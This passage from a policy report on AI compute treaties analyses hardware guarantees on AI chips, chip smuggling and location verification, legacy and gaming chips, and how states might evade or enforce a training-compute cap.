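The 74 per cent limit is correct, but the main text rounds it to 75 per cent, which is slightly too high because 1.35 × 0.75 is just over 1. The appendix gives 1/W as the value of p above which an agreement is stable for any q, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/W. If W is 4, the printed formula gives 25 per cent and the correct one 75 per cent. This second error doesn't affect the table, which follows from the full inequality.

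The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Aarne and Petrie base their probability of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their value for W is a judgement about how much states want to dominate one another. They also treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q in their main example would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent, which would make the agreement harder to keep.

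Verification agreements do better in the model because they lower q. Under a verification agreement, a state that detects a breach can immediately use its own chips without restriction, so the first to break the agreement gains only a small lead. Under a ruleset agreement, the other side remains bound while the lead grows. For example, with W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81 if q is 60 per cent, so neither side has a reason to do it. If q is 85 per cent, breaking it is worth 1.15, and the agreement fails.

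But the model assumes that a state can always choose to break the agreement. That is true of a verification agreement, but under a ruleset agreement the state must first find a way round the mechanism. If flaws that free many chips are rare enough, a ruleset could still be safer, even though a break would do more damage. A ruleset would also prevent both sides from suddenly turning large stocks of unrestricted chips to forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie accept that a ruleset might be more stable if a very short breach, perhaps of a few hours, could give one side a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find it plausible that so short a breach could do so.

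### How long would a firmware guarantee last?

The choice between the two kinds of agreement therefore depends partly on how often someone finds a serious flaw. AI systems that are good at finding software flaws make the search easier for both attackers and defenders. Before a release, the parties could run such systems on the guarantee processor's firmware and fix what they find. If the design is open source, every party can do this for itself. A small and simple program may not have many flaws to find, so better AI could make the firmware more secure in the long run.

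After firmware is released, finding flaws faster helps attackers more than defenders, because the parties still need time to agree on a patch and install it. Suppose a flaw would once have stayed hidden for five years, so a three-month delay in patching it would have mattered little. If AI systems can find the same flaw within a month, a state and its rivals may discover it at about the same time, and the state can exploit it for the three months before the patch is installed.

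There is little direct evidence of how this would work for AI chips. The studies by Petrie, by Petrie and Aarne, and by Baker and colleagues rely on public documents, interviews and technical analysis. None of them tested an AI chip's firmware against attacks by human experts or AI systems, so they can't show how long a given version would remain secure.

Three months could be long enough to break a compute cap. If 50,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can ignore an update until the current licence runs out, which is a reason to make licences shorter. With weekly licences, the same chips could do only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations before they had to install the update, provided every state required to sign it had done so. Frequent renewals are a burden, particularly at facilities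 kept offline for security, but one-way data links could deliver the licences without letting data out.

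## What happens when chips are smuggled or go missing?

A protected chip keeps applying its rules wherever someone takes it. Its buyer has to get past the guarantee processor and the enclosure before using it freely, which the buyer of an ordinary smuggled chip can do at once. Diversion by itself therefore gives a cheat little except privacy, because inspectors can't visit a chip they can't locate and engineers can attack it for as long as they like. One of the main attacks on a flexHEG system, according to Aarne and Petrie, is to divert devices from legitimate data centres, tamper with them and build a secret data centre out of them.

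This creates the missing chips problem, in which the verifier can't tell whether a registered chip that nobody can find is lying broken in a warehouse or running forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but they expect the system to govern the most powerful models anyway. Whether it could depends on how many chips are missing. At the rate assumed earlier, 50,000 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. 5,000 chips would need about 19 months, though they would still give engineers plenty to practise on.

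### How a chip leaves the registry

The best-documented route is resale through intermediaries. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

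An owner can also falsify records to show chips at one address while they run at another. A chip that is switched on can attest to its identity, but the label on a sealed box is weak evidence of what is inside. Theft is harder to interpret, because an owner who reports a stolen lorryload of chips may be a victim or may have arranged the theft.

A state could also declare the chips lost or destroyed, saying that they burned in a fire or sank with a ship. Inspectors can roughly count the remains of burned chips, but not chips at the bottom of the sea. In smuggling cases the authorities are usually trying to find the missing goods, but under a treaty, the government that runs the customs service and the police might itself be hiding them.

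### What US export controls show

The best available evidence on missing chips comes from US export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Unlike a treaty, these controls are one country's law, and China never agreed to them. The chips they cover also have no flexHEG enclosures or expiring licences. Fewer chips might go missing under a treaty with a registry that tracked them from the factory, but such a treaty would also have to deal with governments hiding their own chips.

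US prosecutors have alleged large-scale smuggling. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and a November 2025 indictment alleged a route through Thailand and Malaysia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* mentions charges against China-linked rings over Nvidia processors worth more than $160 million. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud over servers that, Reuters reported, may have contained Nvidia chips. Charges are accusations, and courts may not accept the prosecutors' figures.

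Journalists and researchers have tried to measure the trade as a whole. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The office of US senator Mike Rounds said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports. It also traced the owners of what it calls a "$4.6B chip importer" under US scrutiny, but that figure is not a count of smuggled goods.

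By one estimate, about 140,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Kellerman cites this figure in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* and reports that it would amount to about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training models and 6 per cent of its capacity for running them. Higher estimates put these shares at 40 and 30 per cent. If all 140,000 chips were in one place and worked at the rate assumed above, they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so such a cluster may not exist, but a state that diverted its own chips could keep them together.

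Chip smuggling can also leave traces in finished models. Before training, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the chip that generates them. According to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, US researcher Will Depue found that some of this pattern survives training. In November 2026 he reported traces of Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation under strict US export restrictions, in six models from four Chinese companies. He had tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the results matched the named hardware every time. But the method identifies the type of chip, not its location, so the companies could have used chips in another country.

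### What Nvidia has said

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Transformer reported. In October 2026, according to Infobae, the company sent *MIT Technology Review* a weaker denial, saying that the diversion authorities and the press had found was "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already had. This could be true of the cases found so far even if the higher estimates of smuggling are right, because those estimates try to include undetected smuggling.

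Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang changed his position on chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, said it had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

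The hearing also covered Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said that Megaspeed blocked some inspections when Nvidia investigated shipments to the company, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed says it obeys export control law.

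Nvidia could stop selling to a buyer on suspicion alone because a company can usually choose its customers. A treaty body that wanted to cut off a member state after a blocked inspection would have to justify the decision to that state and its allies, possibly with no more proof than Nvidia has.

### Checking location by signal delay

Delay-based location checking uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. GPS doesn't suit the task, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer describes a method that works roughly like this:

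1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip.
2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that only it should hold.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 km from a server for each millisecond a signal takes to travel between them and back. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is no more than 600 km away, which rules out China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer.

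A slow answer proves much less, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects that owners could easily route the signals through other machines. Rerouting would disguise where a chip is, but it adds delay, so it couldn't make a distant chip look close.

Someone who stole a chip's key could fake its location. A machine next to the landmark server could use the key to answer quickly in the name of a chip thousands of kilometres away. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

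The method is fairly cheap. IAPS estimated that it would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied the options for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, they judged that signal checks and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that signal checks were more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably combine signal checks with a few inspections. Infobae dates CSET's finding on cost to September 2026.

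*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. Small equipment delays make the result less precise, and a tenth of a millisecond can add as much as 15 km to the possible distance. An accuracy of 20 miles is usually good enough for export controls, which only need to establish which country a chip is in. But a circle with that radius covers about twice the area of Greater London, so a state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across the city and they would still pass the check.

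A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its work as separate things to verify. In Hoefer's example, a processor in Singapore might serve a US company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. This matters less for a compute cap, because a working protected chip applies the cap to every user.

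### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip has to be switched on and connected before it can answer. Huang told the Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery, so many honest owners would have silent chips. The verifier would need different evidence for each possible explanation:

| Where the silent chip may be | What would settle the matter |
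|---|---|
| In storage | Someone opens the box and switches the chip on |
| In transit | The chip answers after it arrives |
| In place, but broken | An inspector examines the dead chip |
| At a site kept offline for security | An inspector visits the site |
| In a secret facility | A search or an intelligence agency finds it |

If a registry holds a million chips and 5 per cent of them are in boxes or on ships at any time, 50,000 chips will be silent for innocent reasons, as many as the example training run needs. A state could hide some diverted chips among them for months. Inspectors could not open every box, but they could open a random sample unless the owner refused access, as Megaspeed did.

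A separate tracker can follow a box while the chip inside is off. Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência* cites a Reuters report that US officials had secretly put trackers in shipments of AI servers, some in the packaging and some inside the computers. But a tracker in the packaging shows only where the packaging went, and a government that expects trackers will search for them. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. Other states would then have to decide whether to believe the agency.

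The parties could instead agree on a deadline and treat any chip that sends no signal for 90 days as missing. They then wouldn't have to argue about the first weeks of each chip's silence. Someone would still have to grant exceptions for offline sites and construction delays.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already perform some of these checks. It began as an optional program for monitoring a data centre's processors. TRT World reports that it estimates location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software has been generally available since May 2026. It can also attest to the identity and configuration of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not of older chips such as the H100.

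On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors by Nvidia's count, or about 2.5 per cent of the nearly 4 million data-centre chips it shipped in 2023 alone, by the estimate given earlier. A rival government would find it hard to accept the tool in a treaty, because the customer installs the software and Nvidia runs the service that receives the results. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned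 Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early December 2026 Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

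The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The bill would also let companies use site inspections or sworn statements instead of signal checks. It has to allow some alternative because a landmark server can't reach a data centre that is kept offline.

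The bill would help officials locate chips but would not let them disable any. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety campaign page supporting the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. That clause would not ban them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

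### Could an expiring licence settle the question?

An expiring licence can stop a smuggled or missing chip from working without anyone having to find it, as long as the chip's protection holds. This is the best argument for automating enforcement in these cases.

A smuggled chip keeps working until its licence runs out. Petrie's firmware licence, described in the previous section, counts clock cycles rather than days, so it doesn't run down while the chip is switched off. If someone stole 50,000 chips, each with a full licence for just under eight days of use, the chips could still perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, roughly an eighth of the 10²⁶ cap.

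Someone also has to stop renewing the missing chip's licence. A licence is a small signed file, so a dishonest owner can claim that the chip has never moved, request a renewal and forward it to wherever the chip is. To prevent this, the issuer must first decide that the chip is missing. It could automate that decision by renewing licences only for chips that have recently passed a location check. But then a chip at an offline site or behind a faulty network link would stop working through no fault of its owner. The owner would appeal, and an official would have to judge whether the excuse was genuine. The rule would also miss a chip that had moved only a few miles, because the chip would still pass the check.

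None of this helps once someone has broken the chip, because a chip that its guarantee processor no longer controls can run without a licence. Missing chips make such a break more likely. A state that diverted 1,000 chips could use them to make the thousand attempts in the earlier example at a site unknown to inspectors. If it reported the chips destroyed in a fire, it would expect their licences to lapse and could explain why none of them was sending an "all OK" signal.

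A treaty could penalize a state for reporting missing chips without anyone having to accuse it of lying. Suppose the treaty limits how many AI chips each state may hold and counts every missing chip against that limit until the state accounts for it. A state that loses 2,000 chips then can't replace them, whether or not the loss was honest. But a state that had lost its chips in a real fire would ask for its allowance back, and an inspector would have to decide whether the wreckage contained 2,000 chips or only 1,500.

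## What can be done about chips made before the rules?

Legacy chips, meaning AI chips made before a treaty required protection, have no protection to bypass. If a treaty came into force tomorrow, every AI chip in the world would be a legacy chip, and its owner could use it for a forbidden training run without a physical attack or firmware exploit.

### How many there are and who owns them

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the world's AI computing power from company accounts, customs records and press reports. Because chips differ in speed, it also counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*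 credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the world total is also about 20 million H100-equivalents.

The stock of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped chips it makes with Google that had the computing power of 2 million H100s. If total sales have kept to this trend, the world's stock will equal more than 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

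Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter. That is just under 6 per cent of the total. It probably leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

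All of these figures are estimates. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch usually counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, but the chip may only have reached the company that assembles the server by then. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little information about the clusters is public.

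Some legacy chips would be easier to bring under control than others. Baker and colleagues note that versions of secure boot and confidential computing are already common because they help against ordinary cyberattacks. Nvidia's H100 has both, and the company's Fleet Intelligence software can attest to the identity of its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H100's generation, Hopper. Firmware could therefore add some controls to many of the largest clusters. But none of these chips has a guarantee processor or a secure enclosure, and about a third of the world's AI computing power comes from chips designed by companies other than Nvidia.

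### Why a falling share is not enough

Legacy chips will make up a shrinking share of total computing power as the industry grows. Suppose that every new chip is protected from a certain date and all legacy chips stay in use. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, their share falls to 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6.4 per cent after three.

However, 2.5 is the growth rate of sales, and the total stock has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow about 2.7 times in 2026, and its growth will then settle towards 2.5 times a year.

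| Growth of total computing power | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year, as in 2025 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.7 times a year, falling towards 2.5 | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 times a year | 67% | 44% | 30% |

The share of chips that are old and unprotected could fall most slowly if the treaty also limited how many chips anyone could make or own, because fewer protected chips would be added.

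Delaying the rules greatly increases the number of legacy chips, though it doesn't change these percentages. At the growth rate in the middle row, a requirement starting at the end of 2028 would leave about 17 times as much unprotected computing power as one starting at the end of 2025. Ansari does not expect protected chips to be widespread before 2032 to 2034.

In any case, what a cheat needs is a certain amount of computing power, whatever share of the world's total that happens to be. Take 100,000 H100s that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that spend 40 per cent of their capacity on useful work. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they do:

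100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is three times a cap of 10²⁶ and about 60 per cent of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that xAI used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in July 2026. The same cluster would match Grok 4 in 145 days. It might need only about 73 with 8-bit arithmetic, which major AI companies now use for training and which the H100 runs nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so a tenth of that number could handle several.

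A cluster of this size is not unusual. The largest AI data centre in the world had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The stock of chips at the end of 2025 was enough for 200 such clusters. Three years after a requirement took effect, legacy chips would have fallen to 6 per cent of the total but would still be enough for 200 clusters.

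### Better algorithms and ageing hardware

Better algorithms let the same chips produce a more capable model. As an illustration, if the number of operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, in three years a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would achieve what takes 2.5 × 10²⁷ today.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances also help the developers with the most computing power. These developers should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, so an agreement only has to govern the moving frontier. This is a good answer if the agreement lets the frontier move, but it is much weaker under a fixed compute cap, because law-abiding developers must stop at 10²⁶ operations while the cheat can use its old chips to reach three times that. The law-abiding side would still have far more chips for running its models, which would help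 with defence, but its best model might be worse than the cheat's.

A cheat would lose computing power as its chips wore out, but slowly. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exact figures are controversial. If a tenth of the 100,000 chips failed each year, about 73,000 would be left after three years, and the 90-day run would take 123 days.

AI companies stop training their best models on a chip well before it wears out. According to Epoch AI, the median time between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. Companies switch because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. A state planning a forbidden training run has no such reason to upgrade, since all the newer chips would enforce the cap.

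Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. But electricity costs little compared with the chips themselves. At 1,000 watts per chip, doubled to cover cooling and the rest of the building, 100,000 chips draw 200 megawatts. Over 90 days, at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $35 million, or just over 1 per cent of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. A cheat would probably worry more about hiding a building that uses 200 megawatts.

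### Taking a census

Dealing with legacy chips requires knowing where they are. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. They think it could fairly easily cover a very high share of chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require these companies to keep records. They would set a low registration threshold so that the parties could later extend oversight to weaker chips if those proved dangerous.

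The makers' records are essential because outsiders can't do this from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that public data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch's sales estimates cover far more, but a significant minority of the chips in its ownership data belong to unnamed "Other" customers.

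A census can account for nearly all chips and still miss enough for a forbidden run. Suppose makers' records show sales of 20 million H100-equivalents. Owners declare 19.7 million and produce the remains of another 200,000. The census has accounted for 99.5 per cent of the stock, but the missing 0.5 per cent is 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the entire cluster in the example.

Aarne and Petrie accept that perfect coverage would be difficult, partly because governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. They expect the uncovered chips to provide about as little computing power as other marginal sources, such as gaming cards. That may be true in countries where large public companies own most of the chips, but it is a less safe assumption for China, where Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

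The count also has to stay correct. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread training over several sites and because a hidden site may be hard to detect. These inspections could begin immediately, but only where governments allow them.

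### Adding protection to old chips

Once owners have declared their chips, engineers could fit some of them with the missing hardware. Aarne and Petrie say that "some fraction" could "hopefully" go back for retrofitting. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites an estimate that retrofitting flexHEG components would take two to four years if the work goes smoothly. It also warns that a retrofit is more vulnerable than protection designed into the chip. The post mentions a November 2024 demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype, but says that no flexHEG project was active when it was written, in about early 2026.

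The alternative is to replace the chips. The same post estimates that this would take perhaps three to five years for the major data centres. Recent growth suggests it could go faster, because in 2025 the industry shipped twice as much computing power as the world had at the start of the year. If protected chips were available and all production went into replacements, the entire stock could be replaced in well under a year. But the owners would have to give up a year's growth, and they would want to know that their rivals were doing the same.

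Devices outside the chip could be an easier retrofit. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds:

- **Network taps** intercept the data that chips send one another, so that a verifier can compare it with what the owner says the chips are doing.
- **Analog sensors** measure things like power use. The verifier works out how much computing the cluster must have done and checks whether the owner's declared work adds up to that amount.

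Baker and colleagues think such devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, because engineers can optimise them for security without redesigning the AI chip. But the strongest taps would need changes to the hardware around the chip, and the sensor method probably needs separate computers, trusted by both sides, to rerun samples of the declared work. Both methods still have unsolved technical problems, and they mainly produce evidence that someone has to interpret. If the measured work exceeds the declared work by 3 per cent, for example, someone has to decide whether the owner hid a training run or the sensors were slightly wrong.

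Firmware updates could reach old chips soonest, within a year in Petrie's best case, but the first update needs the owner's cooperation. Old chips have no expiring licence that would make owners return for updates, so a chip that stays offline with its old firmware will keep working until it breaks.

Retrofits, taps and updates thus all depend on the census, because they can convert only the chips that owners bring forward and not the missing 0.5 per cent.

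### Moving, limiting or destroying them

If engineers can't protect the chips, the parties could move them to places where inspectors can watch them. This would be practical in the United States because ownership is already concentrated. The five largest owners could put their legacy chips under cameras without moving many of them. Smaller owners would have to sell their chips or send them to a shared site. Governments would probably object to a site abroad, since whoever controls the building could cut off their access to the chips.

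Old chips in a monitored site could still do useful work under Scher and Thiergart's "interconnect bandwidth limits", which restrict how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips answering users' questions mostly need to send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Each group could run a finished model efficiently but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspectors would not have to see anyone's code. They would need continued access to the building to check that nobody plugged in a faster cable.

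A slow connection is the closest that legacy chips can come to automatic enforcement. It limits the chips whatever the owner intends, but people have to guard it.

A simpler rule would limit the size of any cluster of unprotected chips. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But developers can link separate sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, and twenty of them would equal the cluster in the example. They therefore think a treaty might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The parties would also have to define a cluster. Two buildings a kilometre apart joined by a fast cable are obviously one cluster for training purposes, but it is less clear whether the chips of two companies in different cities count as one cluster when both rent capacity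 to the same customer.

Aarne and Petrie would let the parties tighten the limit if inspections were going badly or if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and relax it if things went well. That is sensible, but it means the parties would have to renegotiate the limit regularly.

The most thorough remedy is to buy the chips and destroy them. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the stock at the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion. That is nearly twice the $318 billion the world invested in AI infrastructure that year, according to the research firm IDC (as *Weekly* reports). The price would fall over time, because computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. A buyer could start with chips at the end of their commercial life, which their owners would be glad to sell.

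A generous price might also bring in smuggled chips, if the buyer asked no questions about where they came from. But a government that wanted its chips for a forbidden run wouldn't sell them. The buyer would need to check that each chip was genuine and then destroy it where both sides could watch. Aarne and Petrie suggest a trusted facility for destroying failed flexHEG devices, and that facility could destroy legacy chips too.

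### Should gaming cards be exempt?

Dealing with every old chip in data centres would still leave the graphics cards that people buy for games. Aarne and Petrie say Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-centre chips and may be better value. They still think a treaty could probably exempt gaming cards, as long as the parties made reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling and to make the cards less useful in large clusters.

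Aarne and Petrie argue partly that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably soon notice a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale. They also doubt that enough of these cards exist for a serious stockpile, and point out that buying a larger share of them would be more obvious. Smaller groups could get some cards, but would be unlikely to pose a significant threat without access to a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Restrictions would burden trade and ordinary users, and would do little about the cards already in people's homes, which nobody could realistically recall.

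Cost alone would not stop a state from using gaming cards for a large training run. Suppose that a gaming card has a third of an H100's speed and that its slower connections halve the share of that speed a training run can use. The state would then need 600,000 cards to match 100,000 H100s. At an assumed $2,000 each, the cards would cost $1.2 billion, less than the H100s would cost.

So the exemption depends on someone noticing if a state gathers large numbers of exempt cards. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. The record of chip smuggling is discouraging. If Epoch's median estimate is right, buyers got 660,000 H100-equivalents into China while the US government was trying to stop them. But they did this over several years and through many separate networks, while a state would have to bring its 600,000 cards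 together in one or a few places, with the buildings and power to run them. On balance, the exemption looks reasonable for a treaty that only caps large training runs.

The case for the exemption looks weaker if a treaty also tries to control what people do with finished models. The argument about small groups assumes that they can't get a powerful model's weights, but many developers publish theirs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that anyone will probably have access to the capabilities of today's best models within a year. A small group could download such a model and adapt it on gaming cards without stealing anything. The exemption would need a separate rule against publishing the most dangerous models, and that rule would not recall models already published.

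Banning or restricting the cards would hurt researchers who rely on them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts 6,557 citations of one gaming card, the RTX 4090, in AI research papers, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Many of the researchers who use it are academics who can't afford anything better. Aarne and Petrie mention a milder option, a small tax on cards with fast networking or few limits on what software they run. This would steer most gamers towards cards that are hard to combine into a cluster.

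### Factories outside the agreement

The supply of unprotected chips will also continue if a country with its own factories, most obviously China, stays out of the agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, but describes them as five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, which bases the conversion on each chip's theoretical speed. Even at that rate, Huawei would need only about ten weeks to make enough chips for the 100,000-H100 cluster.

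The Institute for Progress argues that Chinese companies can't produce AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking machinery. This gives a treaty some time, but China might want those restrictions lifted in return for joining. If it joined, its factories would come under the same rules as everyone else's, and the remaining danger would be secret production by a member.

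Factories are easier to watch than chips, since so much of the supply chain runs through TSMC and ASML. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of both factories and important chipmaking machines, with random inspections to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips and that each machine is where its owner says it is. But Huawei already makes its chips through a separate supply chain, so a registry built around TSMC's factories and ASML's best machines would not cover them.

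The parties would also have to agree on which chips need protection. On protected chips, a state can't loosen the rules without the other parties' signatures. Aarne and Petrie point out that nothing comparable would stop a state with its own factories from making unprotected chips fast enough to require protection. They expect the parties to renegotiate the speed threshold continuously. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated in the 2030s, so more states may be able to make such unprotected chips by the time protected ones are widespread.

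## How would inspectors find tampering, and how often would they be wrong?

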